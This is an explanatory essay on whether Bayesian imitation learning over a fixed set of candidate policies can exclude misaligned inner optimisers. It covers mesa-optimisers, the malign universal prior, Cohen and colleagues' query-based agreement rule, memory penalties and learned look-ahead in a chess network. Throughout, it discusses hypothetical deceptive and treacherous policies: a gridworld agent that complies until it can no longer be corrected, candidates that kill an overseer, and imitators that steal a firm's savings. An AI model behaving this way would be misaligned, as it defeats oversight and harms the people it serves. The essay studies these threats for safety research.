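# Can learning from a fixed set of candidate policies exclude misaligned inner optimisers?

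## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples to act as a demonstrator, usually a person, would act. One way to build such a program is to fix in advance a set of possible descriptions of the demonstrator's behaviour and have the program learn which ones fit as examples come in. If the set is rich enough, some of these descriptions may be planners with goals of their own, which match the demonstrator for as long as matching serves those goals and then do something else. Can the builder guarantee that no such planner ends up choosing the actions, or at least that it can do no harm the demonstrator would not have done?

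### Policies, candidates and weights

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a high-end travel agency, where the demonstrator looks after three fussy clients. When one of them needs a restaurant for the night, she sends four yes-or-no answers to the team that finds one, saying whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. Her answers vary from night to night because many clients like variety. She decides by intuition and could not write down her probabilities, so the agency cannot program them in. An imitator that took over most of the recommendations would still save her a lot of time.

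Suppose the programmers at least know that, for each client and each question, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Twelve such probabilities specify a policy, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible policies. This set is the candidate class, Π. In general, Π can be any finite or countable set of policies. Realisability is the assumption that the demonstrator's policy, π^d, is in Π, as it is here.

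The learner starts by giving every candidate π a prior weight w(π), a positive number that stands for the probability that π is the demonstrator's policy. The weights add up to 1. After a history h, the posterior weight is

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(a_k | h_k),

where a_k is the action at step k, h_k is the history before it, and the product runs only over the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action. (The imitator's own choices are no evidence about her.) Take one client's Michelin-star question and give the three possible values equal weight. The demonstrator answers yes three times. The value 1 gave that run a probability of 1, the value 2/3 gave it 8/27, and the value 1/3 gave it 1/27, so the weights move from a third each to 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. A single no on the fourth night eliminates the value 1 for good and leaves 0.8 and 0.2 for the other two. When the learner wants more evidence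 it can make a query, which means that it does not act at that step and lets the demonstrator choose.

So far this is ordinary Bayesian prediction. Imitation is harder because the learner's output changes what happens next. A program that mislabels a photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. But if the imitator sends a client who insists on Michelin stars to a restaurant without one, the client quits, and nobody can restart the relationship. Cohen and colleagues therefore work in a setting that never resets, and they judge the imitator by whether events such as a client quitting stay rare. Clients hardly ever quit when the demonstrator makes the recommendations, and the same should be true when the imitator makes most of them.

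### Inner optimisers

No candidate in the travel-agency class could pursue a goal, since each is a list of twelve numbers. Cohen and colleagues also consider the richer class of all programs that compute a policy, which could include candidates that pursue goals because a program can contain a planner.

The standard vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

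A training process is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible models for one that scores well on what Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. Sometimes the model it finds will be an optimiser too. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, and no programmer writes it down. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

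Their toy example of a gap is a maze in which every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate just as competently, but to a red object instead of a door.

With a fixed candidate class Π, Bayesian updating serves as the training process, searching Π for policies that predict the demonstrator well. The base objective is good prediction, and an inner optimiser is a candidate that chooses its actions by searching for ones that serve some goal.

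It matters whose goal a candidate's search pursues. The travel agent presumably plans too, and an accurate model of a person who plans has to reproduce the planning somehow, perhaps by searching for ways to achieve her goals. A builder who rejected every candidate that optimises anything might therefore reject π^d as well. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, allows for this by writing "(malign)" before "mesa-optimizers" when he states the problem. The word belongs in the problem statement for approaches that try to block only the bad inner optimisers, but not for approaches that try to avoid inner optimisers altogether.

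### Why a treacherous policy passes every test of past behaviour

The red-seeking agent fails without reasoning about its trainers. Hubinger and colleagues use a second toy example to describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment. An agent moves on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the agent after each of the first two but not later. Assume the agent's world model includes all of this. If it goes to B immediately, the trainers correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. A search over plans therefore selects the second plan, and the trainers see no fault in the first two episodes.

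Learning doesn't modify the candidates in a fixed class, but a candidate that predicts badly loses posterior weight, and with it any influence over the actions. A candidate that plans ahead therefore has much the same reason to imitate the demonstrator for now as a model that training can modify. A treacherous policy is a candidate that acts like the demonstrator until it can gain by acting otherwise.

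The formula for posterior weights shows why evidence does not expose it. Call the treacherous candidate π^T. As long as it gives every action the same probability as π^d does, the two candidates' products are identical, factor by factor, and cancel:

w(π^T | h) / w(π^d | h) = w(π^T) / w(π^d).

The ratio stays at its prior value. If π^T began with a hundred times the weight of the true policy, π^d, it still has a hundred times the weight after ten million examples. Testing on held-out records of the demonstrator's behaviour can't distinguish the two policies either, because both get the same score. Evidence that distinguishes them appears only at the step where π^T departs from the demonstrator's behaviour, and if the learner acts on π^T at that step, the damage occurs at the same time.

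A low average error is weak reassurance because, as Demski points out, a guarantee of very few errors still allows one at a very important time. He also uses "malign hypothesis" for any hypothesis with catastrophic output, whether or not it runs a search internally. This definition is sensible, since a policy that copies the demonstrator for a million steps and then takes a catastrophic action would do the same harm whether or not it had planned to.

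### Three things that "exclude" can mean

When someone claims that a learning method excludes misaligned inner optimisers, the claim can be any of these:

- (a) No candidate contains an inner optimiser with other goals.
- (b) Some candidates may contain one, but the learner never selects such a candidate.
- (c) An inner optimiser with other goals may be present, but it cannot bring about events that the demonstrator would not.

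The first is a claim about Π alone, and the builder could in principle settle it before the learner sees any data. The travel-agency class satisfies it trivially, but is useless for anything except yes-or-no answers about restaurants. A class broad enough to hold an accurate model of a person at work is unlikely to satisfy it. Demski says the most obvious way to avoid mesa-optimisers is to exclude them from the search space or from the results of the search, which roughly correspond to (a) and (b). He does not think the standard method, a preference for short or fast models, is known to achieve either.

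A Bayesian learner may never settle on one candidate, so for such a learner, "selects" in meaning (b) has to mean that the candidate influences the learner's actions. Because of the cancellation above, a treacherous policy that has matched the demonstrator so far keeps its weight relative to π^d, so more data will not exclude it while π^d remains. A guarantee of (b) would have to come from the prior or from inspecting the candidates' internals.

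Under (c), the inner optimiser can stay in the class indefinitely with a large posterior weight, and the guarantee covers only what happens in the world. Cohen and colleagues' main result is a guarantee of this kind. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, they can put an upper bound on its probability when the imitator runs instead. They obtain this bound by having the imitator act only as far as its leading candidates agree, and query the demonstrator otherwise.

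Stated as a bound on events, (c) is stronger than the other two in one respect, because it covers harm from honest mistakes as well as from hostile planning, whereas a class free of inner optimisers could still be full of bad imitators. It is also weaker in some respects. It is defined relative to the demonstrator, so it gives no protection against harm that the demonstrator would have done anyway. It also doesn't remove all of the inner optimiser's influence. In Demski's account of learners that act on consensus, a malign hypothesis can still block any output by disagreeing, which takes up the demonstrator's time even if it does no worse harm.

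Published guarantees have to be read against this list, since a title or an abstract may suggest one meaning while the theorem delivers another.

### Where the question came from

The worry began with the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which is often used as a model of perfect induction. It gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, with less weight for longer programs. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign", as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts, and Mark Xu set out the argument at more length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Very short programs can specify whole universes (Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells under a few simple rules, already gives rich behaviour), and agents with preferences may well arise in some of them. If those agents work out that somebody is using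 the prior to make decisions, they have a reason to make their universe's output predict well until a useful moment, and then predict something that serves them.

This problem is closely connected to imitation, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* poses it as predicting a human. A person thinks for a year in a sealed room, and the users ask the predictor in advance for the bits the person will produce. A hypothesis with its own goals could then shape what the users take to be the person's conclusion.

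Not everybody accepts the argument. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* reports that it never made sense to its author. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives one reason for doubt: if ideal reasoning takes seriously the possibility that someone is simulating us and will interfere, then we should too, and the prior is not under attack. Its author later came to agree somewhat with Christiano. The dispute is less pressing for a builder than it looks, because the cancellation of weights holds whether or not a treacherous policy comes from a simulated universe. The dispute does bear on how much prior weight such policies have.

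In February 2021 Michael Cohen announced the imitation result in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He claimed (c) in the first paragraph, though the title sounds like (a) or (b). He wrote that the construction bounds what mesa-optimisers could accomplish, and that eliminating them in practice may still be hard. In the discussion below the post he narrowed the claim further, to a solution in theory for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Evan Hubinger first objected that the post assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian. He dropped the objection after another reader pointed out that Bayesian updating itself selects among models, some of which may be optimisers, and so can select the wrong one.

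A commenter raised the sharpest challenge in that discussion by proposing a candidate class made up entirely of optimisers. Each candidate picks the action that maximises its own reward function. They all share the same detailed model of the world, but only one has the demonstrator's reward function. The demonstrator works alone with the machine and keeps a hammer at hand to smash it as soon as it misbehaves. The best course for every candidate with a different reward function is therefore to do exactly what the demonstrator expects until the demonstrator is distracted. Those candidates then all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator, and they begin to disagree only afterwards.

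This class fails (a) by construction, and no amount of good behaviour beforehand would have made it smaller. Whether (c) holds depends on whether π^d is still among the policies the learner consults at the fatal step. If it is, its action differs from the others', and the learner queries instead of acting. The commenter, considering ten billion candidates, thought π^d would probably have dropped out by then. Cohen replied that a low enough threshold for consulting a candidate can make that arbitrarily unlikely.

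## Choosing the candidate policies

The most direct way to keep misaligned inner optimisers from ever choosing an action is to leave them all out of the candidate class, which is meaning (a). But the class must also contain the demonstrator's policy, and it is hard to meet both requirements.

### A class wide enough for a person

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a class that would include almost any demonstrator: all programs that compute a policy in linear time, meaning that computing time grows at most in proportion to the length of the history. Each program gets a prior weight proportional to 2 to the minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The time limit makes the learner computable but hardly restricts planning. A program may use any fixed number of operations per step of history, so a candidate can search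 over plans whenever it has to act, and the search can grow as the history does.

Removing every planner from the candidate policies would probably remove π^d too, and the task of imitating a person favours planners. Hubinger and colleagues list the presence of people among the conditions that make inner optimisers more likely. People often optimise, so a system that can reason about people can probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimising. This makes imitating a person one of the worst tasks for keeping optimisers out.

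The builder may struggle to delete only the planners with the wrong goals, because a small addition to another program in Π can introduce one. Suppose Π contains a program for π^d. An added instruction could make it hand control to a planner with some other goal from step 1,000,000 on. If that planner is fast enough, the edited program still runs in linear time, so it is in Π too. If the addition takes 300 bits, the edited program starts with about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ of the original's weight, which is tiny but positive. The same construction works in any class that allows small additions to its members.

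Edited copies at least start with much less prior weight than the program they copy. Planners that contain no copy of the demonstrator are more worrying. Such a candidate might combine a general method for modelling the world with a simple goal, and infer that imitation serves that goal for now. Nobody knows whether the shortest program of this kind is shorter than the shortest honest model of a particular person. The answer also depends on the programming language, since a built-in planning command would make planners short. Cohen and colleagues point out that the relative lengths of programs vary with the language and that there are no clear criteria for choosing one.

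The builder could satisfy (a) to the letter by admitting only candidates that run no interesting algorithm, but this doesn't help. Hubinger and colleagues note that a tabular model, which stores the right output for every input separately, is never an inner optimiser. A table for a person's replies to messages of 100 characters, with 27 possible characters, would need 27¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁴³. The bigger problem is that if the rows are independent, the learner would learn nothing, because an example in one row carries no information about any other and, since the input is the whole history, no input ever occurs twice. The class of all such tables also includes one that lists exactly what a treacherous planner would do, and that table would do the same damage even though it contains no search.

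A useful restriction must therefore keep π^d, or a policy very close to it, and drop or heavily penalise policies that match π^d only for a while.

### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues explain with a small model why training would produce an optimiser at all. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which calls for completely different behaviour, and training can apply P bits. It spends f(x) of them on building an algorithm that can itself apply x bits of search to whatever situation it meets, and it spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

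(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Take P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With two situations the best choice is x = 1, which gives 5,000.5 bits per situation against 5,000 without any search, so search is hardly worth having. With 100 situations the best x is 50, and each situation gets 125 bits instead of 100. With 200 situations the whole budget goes into the search algorithm, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of 50. Hubinger and colleagues say themselves that the model rests on questionable simplifications, among them that the cost f(x) doesn't depend on N. It does give a reason to expect search wherever situations are varied and mostly new.

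The model describes a process that builds one system. A Bayesian learner with a fixed class only reweights the candidates it starts with, but this can still favour planners. Among programs of a given length, one that stores separate habits for 200 situations has room for only crude habits, while one that contains a planner can do well in all of them. The planner therefore predicts a competent demonstrator better, and the data raise its weight.

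In ordinary training, the search may also never reach a candidate. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, improves a model by small steps, so it may fail to find a good optimiser if all the neighbouring models are bad. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A Bayesian learner lacks this protection against misaligned optimisers because it gives weight to every candidate in Π from the start, however isolated.

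Most of the other conditions on their list can be read as advice on how to draw the class. They expect fewer inner optimisers under these restrictions:

- a narrow task, so that stored habits suffice;
- a smaller range of algorithms that the model can represent;
- a penalty on computing time, which makes it cheaper to store the results of planning than to plan afresh;
- no memory between steps, so that a candidate can't spread a long computation over several of them.

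A preference for short programs has the opposite effect. It favours planners, because a planner is a compressed form of all the behaviour it would produce. Their example is a long maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, while a general method for solving mazes takes few, so a bias towards brevity may select the general method even if training contains only one maze. The weights of 2 to the minus program length have this bias.

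Each restriction can also remove the demonstrator from the candidate class. A travel agent who avoids recommending the same style of restaurant twice in a row has to remember last night's choice, so no memoryless candidate can match her. A limit on computing time can similarly exclude a demonstrator who thinks hard. If the restrictions have removed π^d, realisability fails, and the guarantees that depend on it need revising. A builder could instead write the planning algorithm into the learner and let the candidates supply only goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this would reduce the benefit of learning a second planner, but it doesn't help with (a), because every candidate would then be an optimiser, as in the hammer example.

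Hubinger and colleagues offer these as hypotheses about what training tends to produce. A guarantee would require showing that a particular restriction always works.

### Can the smallest circuit be treacherous?

The penalty on computing time has attracted the most theoretical attention. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", which is in effect a treacherous policy. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which does not penalize computation, and he suspected that they disappear if one selects purely for efficiency.

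His intuition is that a treacherous predictor has to compute whether to predict well at the moment. During training the answer is always yes, so the part of the circuit that computes it can be replaced with a fixed yes. The new circuit solves the problem equally well with fewer gates, and it no longer has a mechanism for switching to bad predictions. The original circuit therefore wasn't the smallest.

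The part to remove is hard to find because the reasoning about goals may be tangled up with the reasoning about the task. In the extreme case, the reasoning about goals may be cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure can turn the treacherous circuit into a smaller one. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to construct it, which rules out the obvious strategies.

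Readers of *Open question* quickly found cases where the answer is trivially yes. One example is the smallest circuit that simulates any given computer program for a fixed number of steps. If its input is a program that simulates a person, the circuit runs a planner, because the problem contains one. Another reader proposed a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows which games belong to the training set and plays those in the style of a different agent. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains that other agent, and it fails when the later games begin. Christiano expected to have to exclude problems with goal-directed behaviour embedded in them. This exclusion is a serious drawback for imitation, since predicting a person is one of those problems.

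In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued that even for less contrived problems, the smallest circuit that does well can run a deceptive policy. Suppose a set of tasks is so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on average has to learn, by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it. One such task might be classifying new images using a fresh batch of labelled ones. Suppose also that for at least one task, the policy the circuit finds is deceptive. The tasks can be combined into a single task that starts by drawing one of them at random. Performance on the combined task equals average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and it sometimes runs a deceptive policy. Penalising the size of the outer circuit doesn't penalise the size of the policies it finds, because the smallest circuit for finding policies needn't find small ones.

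The argument depends on both suppositions. One can doubt that learning is ever the most efficient solution, because people use machine learning when they can't write the direct program. A minimal circuit is minimal over all programs, including those nobody could write. Storing the answers takes more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm is smaller. It's less clear that it would also be smaller than a clever collection of shortcuts. A later commenter under *Open question* accepts Hubinger's argument as a reasonably convincing negative answer to the original hope, then asks the narrower question of whether the selection for small circuits is itself ever the source of the deception. If it isn't, one might require any learning inside the circuit to use the same precautions as the learning outside,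 though the commenter calls it totally unclear whether this would work.

Even a positive answer would have covered only some of the dangerous candidates. In the discussion, Christiano distinguished goals for which good prediction is a means, such as survival, from goals that merely lead to good performance on the training data, like the red-seeking agent's. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed yes works only for the first kind. A strict limit on computing may make the second kind a bigger problem, because it could replace deceptive candidates with ones that have absorbed the wrong goal. A reader gave human evolution as an example: a creature with little computing power does better if it directly wants tasty food and allies than if it derives everything from a wish to spread its genes, and it keeps wanting them when circumstances change.

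### Penalising memory

Unlike the penalty on circuit size, a penalty on memory is backed by a theorem. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this penalty to a different kind of learner, a reinforcement learner, which chooses actions to earn reward. Its candidates are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow an action. The learner runs in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks only reward within the current episode, which ends before the door can open. It therefore has no incentive to take over the outside world, as long as its world-model describes this situation correctly.

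Learning from a fixed set of candidate policies may not exclude misaligned inner optimisers. Suppose that in one world-model the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another it is the number held in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models have predicted every reward correctly, so no past data can separate them. But under the second model, an agent could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting some outside process that will later alter the cell. Similarly, past data can't separate π^d from a treacherous policy that hasn't yet defected.

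The proposed remedy is a prior that gives the second model less weight. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, which runs in two phases. It has unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ for some β between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world stands still during the episode can wait until the episode ends to update its picture of the world, when memory is unlimited. A model in which outside events during the episode affect its rewards has to track them in the ℓ cells, and each extra cell this requires multiplies its prior weight by β.

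The theorem says that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards, the most probable world-model is always "benign". Roughly, this means that its rewards don't depend on outside events which the episode's own actions have caused. The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the leading model eventually predicts almost perfectly.
2. For small enough β, the leading model very probably ends up using no more episode memory than the true environment, μ. To show this, the proof lumps all models that need more memory into a single rival of μ. The chance that the evidence favours this rival by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c, and a small enough β puts the rival more than a factor of c behind at the start.
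3. Any non-benign model that predicts almost perfectly uses more memory than μ.

A leading model can't be non-benign again and again, because it would have to use both more memory than μ and no more memory than μ.

The third of these is an assumption, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call the Space Requirements Assumption, and the method depends on it. The argument for it is that modelling the room and something else takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This is plausible, but the assumption covers every sufficiently accurate non-benign model, so one compact exception would make it false. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the assumption but points out that a non-benign model may correspond to nothing recognisable in the world. The memory argument gives no reason to expect such models to need more memory. The empirical support is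 slight. Among agents that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment, but the 2019 paper treats this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

The penalty also leaves every non-benign model in the class. It changes which model ranks highest, so its guarantee is of type (b), and it holds only from some unknown episode onwards.

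The same penalty might sort policies under an analogous assumption, that every treacherous policy which imitates the demonstrator accurately needs more memory than π^d. This looks right for the edited copies, since they hold a model of the demonstrator and something more. It's much less obvious for a planner that works out what the demonstrator would do, because the planner might recompute from a few principles what an honest model keeps in memory, and so use more time and less space. The penalty also applies to π^d. Suppose β = 0.01 and a crude model of the demonstrator needs 100 fewer cells than π^d. The crude model then starts with 10²⁰⁰ times the weight of π^d, and if each demonstrated action doubles the odds in favour of π^d, it takes 665 actions for π^d to catch up.

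### Building only from proven parts

The approaches so far start with a wide class of policies and try to remove the misaligned ones. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that this can't work in general, and that one should instead build the class from pieces with proven properties.

Their negative argument applies Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. They assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and either approves or rejects the output. They call a model aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. Suppose a verifier could determine whether any given program is aligned. Then one could write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. If the verdict is "aligned",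 the program produces an output that the judge rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only outputs that the judge approves. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

The theorem is sound, but it only rules out a test that works for every program. A builder could still admit only programs for which somebody has found a proof of good behaviour. The theorem also concerns a program's outputs, which don't determine whether the program runs a search internally. Melo and colleagues present their result as the undecidability of inner alignment, but they show only that it is undecidable whether a program ever misbehaves by the judge's standard.

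A time limit on each step doesn't avoid the problem if the history can grow without end. A linear-time candidate can simulate another program for as many steps as the history is long, and misbehave once that program has stopped. Deciding whether the candidate ever misbehaves then requires deciding whether the other program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every linear-time candidate whether it ever misbehaves.

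Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and admitting anything composed from them. This gives an infinite list of systems that all have the property. Their example is halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, and so does a stack of layers, so every such network halts. If the network's input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs against the judge. For a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, this would take about 10³⁰⁸ checks.

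A proof about the parts of a policy helps only if the property it establishes still holds when the parts are combined. Halting is one such property, because a finite chain of steps that each finish will also finish. But parts that contain no misaligned optimiser can be combined into a policy that does. Addition, multiplication and a simple threshold function are individually harmless, and enough of them can build any network, including one that plans. Nobody has proposed a version of "contains no misaligned optimiser" that is preserved when parts are combined.

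Melo and colleagues also describe a simpler construction, in which a filter runs the judge on each output and substitutes a harmless default if the judge rejects it. This works by definition for any model that halts, but they acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. In imitation learning, a judge that could identify what the demonstrator would do would amount to π^d, which the builder doesn't have. A judge that identified only dangerous actions would be easier to write, and the filter is worth having where someone can write one. However, the filter belongs under (c) because it doesn't change the candidates.

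Agents that act repeatedly pose a further problem. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show how a network that always halts can become part of a system that doesn't, once its outputs feed back into its inputs. They propose forcing the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, which fits badly with an imitator meant to work alongside a demonstrator indefinitely. They also acknowledge that deciding whether a system is aligned is different from making it aligned.

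### Search in networks that have none built in

A builder might hope to exclude misaligned inner optimisers through the choice of architecture, even though these proofs can't exclude them. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and no loops seems poorly suited to planning, and all possible settings of its weights can serve as a candidate class. Several experiments have tested whether training such networks produces look-ahead or search.

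The most detailed evidence comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network with the tree search removed. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it picks a move in a single pass. On its own, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Hubinger and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that a network able to play chess well on its own would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

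Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those, and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. Each solution has at least three moves (the player's, the opponent's reply, and the player's again). If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

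They tested this by activation patching, which means replacing part of the network's internal state with the corresponding part from a slightly altered position and measuring how the output changes. The network keeps a separate internal state for each square of the board. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average effect was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square.

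Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that type in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal states predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and the researchers don't claim that the network uses look-ahead in every position.

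This result bears directly on imitation because Leela's network is trained to predict how the engine's tree search distributes its visits among the possible moves. The network therefore imitates a demonstrator that searches, and it has learned look-ahead that nobody built in. The result is also evidence against the suggestion that hard-coding search would remove the network's need to learn it. The engine has a hard-coded search, but its designers trained the network to predict that search's results, which favours learning to anticipate them.

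The network is an inner optimiser only if it searches, and does so for an explicit objective. The patching results concern the best line of play, and following one line ahead isn't yet a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the same network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies a great deal with the position. That is closer to search, but we would still need to find an explicit objective inside the network, and nothing in these experiments suggests a goal other than good chess.

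A follow-up shows that finding a network's algorithm may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. With selection criteria like those of the earlier study, they counted 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles against 23,601 solved ones. The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, but a preference for safe play in the late layers overrode it. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the internal states against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

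For someone who wants to certify a class, this is awkward. A network can run a look-ahead algorithm whose conclusions don't appear in its moves, so testing its outputs may miss the algorithm. Conversely, finding the algorithm doesn't tell the inspector what the network will do. (Looking for hidden defection inside a single network is a separate problem.)

Sandmann and colleagues also cite findings by Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier examples of learned optimisation, including work by von Oswald and colleagues (2023) on gradient descent carried out inside transformers, the type of network behind language models. They add that those earlier examples come from simple algorithmic tasks and from networks trained specially for research, so the chess result is stronger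 evidence about networks trained for ordinary use.

An accurate imitator of somebody who learns would probably contain a learning algorithm, which is itself an optimiser but need not be treacherous. If the travel agent's recommendations improve as she gets to know a client, then π^d describes how her behaviour changes in response to experience, and a candidate that matches her over a long period has to change in the same way.

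### What the builder can settle in advance

Actions are the only thing that restricting the class can exclude with certainty. If every candidate gives some action probability zero, a learner that takes its actions only from the candidates will never choose it, whatever computation the candidates run. The travel-agency imitator can send only four yes-or-no answers, so the worst it can do is recommend the wrong restaurants. The builder doesn't need a theory of optimisers to exclude an action, but does need to know that the demonstrator never takes it, because otherwise the restriction also removes π^d. The method stops being useful when the harm depends on context. For example, an imitator that writes emails needs every letter of the alphabet, so the builder can't prevent fraudulent emails by forbidding letters.

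A class can also be small enough to examine candidate by candidate. A computer can go through 531,441 lists of twelve probabilities in moments, and each list fully describes what the candidate will do. No comparable check exists for programs or large networks. The limits on time, memory and size may make treacherous candidates rarer or give them less weight, but none has been proved to remove every such candidate and keep a person's policy.

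The prior weights still matter, because the ratio of a treacherous policy's weight to that of π^d stays the same until the treacherous policy defects. If the treacherous policy starts with 10¹² times the weight of π^d, a learner that acts on its single most probable candidate may follow it when it defects. To consult π^d as well, a learner has to include candidates far less probable than its top one.

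## Choosing how the candidates decide an action

After the builder fixes the candidates and their prior weights, the learner still needs a rule for using them to choose an action. It can follow the candidate with the highest posterior weight, or it can average all the candidates by weight. Cohen and colleagues instead use the agreement rule, where the learner acts only to the extent that its leading candidates agree and otherwise queries the demonstrator.

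A small example shows how these rules differ. The demonstrator handles a firm's payments, and the class has three candidates. Two of them, A and B, are treacherous and have weights 0.6 and 0.3. The third is the demonstrator's policy, π^d, with weight 0.1. All three are certain to pay the first nine invoices. At the tenth, A and B would send the firm's savings to an outside account, while π^d would pay the invoice. Because all three act identically on the first nine invoices, their weights are unchanged when the tenth arrives.

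### Following the best candidate, or averaging

A learner that follows the best candidate follows A, and the savings are gone.

A learner that averages gives each action the probability

Σ w(π | h) × π(a | h),

where the sum runs over all candidates. The transfer gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and paying the invoice gets 0.1. (Drawing one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and doing what it would do leads to the same probabilities.) So the firm keeps its savings one time in ten.

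Averaging over the candidates works well in ordinary prediction, where the learner sees the right answer after every step. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates with nearly equal weights. One is always right, and the others each err once, at different steps. If they err in order of rank, a learner that follows the top-ranked candidate makes 999 errors, because each time it drops one candidate, it switches to the next one to err. A learner that averages gives the erring candidate only its share of the remaining weight, so its expected number of errors is 1/1000 + 1/999 + … + 1/2, or about 6.5. More generally, Cohen and colleagues say that error bounds tend to grow with 1/w(π^d) when the learner follows the best single candidate, but only with the logarithm of 1/w(π^d) when it averages.

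These bounds count errors without regard to what they cost. In the payments example, either learner needs only one error to lose the savings.

Neither learner corrects its weights after the mistake, because neither updates on its own actions. Updating on them would be worse. A and B gave the transfer probability 1 and π^d gave it probability 0, so the learner would count its own theft as evidence that the demonstrator steals, and would permanently eliminate π^d.

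### The agreement rule

The agreement rule works in four steps.

1. **Update.** The learner updates the posterior weights by the formula given earlier, using only the queried steps.

2. **Form the top set.** It ranks the candidates by posterior weight as π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. Candidate πₙ belongs to the top set if

   w(πₙ | h) ≥ α × [w(π₁ | h) + … + w(πₙ | h)].

   A candidate therefore needs at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.

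3. **Take the minimum.** The learner itself takes action a with probability

   m(a | h) = the lowest π(a | h) among the candidates in the top set.

4. **Query with the rest.** Where the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The learner queries with the probability left over,

   θ(h) = 1 − Σ m(a | h),

   where the sum runs over all actions. The demonstrator then chooses, and her choice enters the next update.

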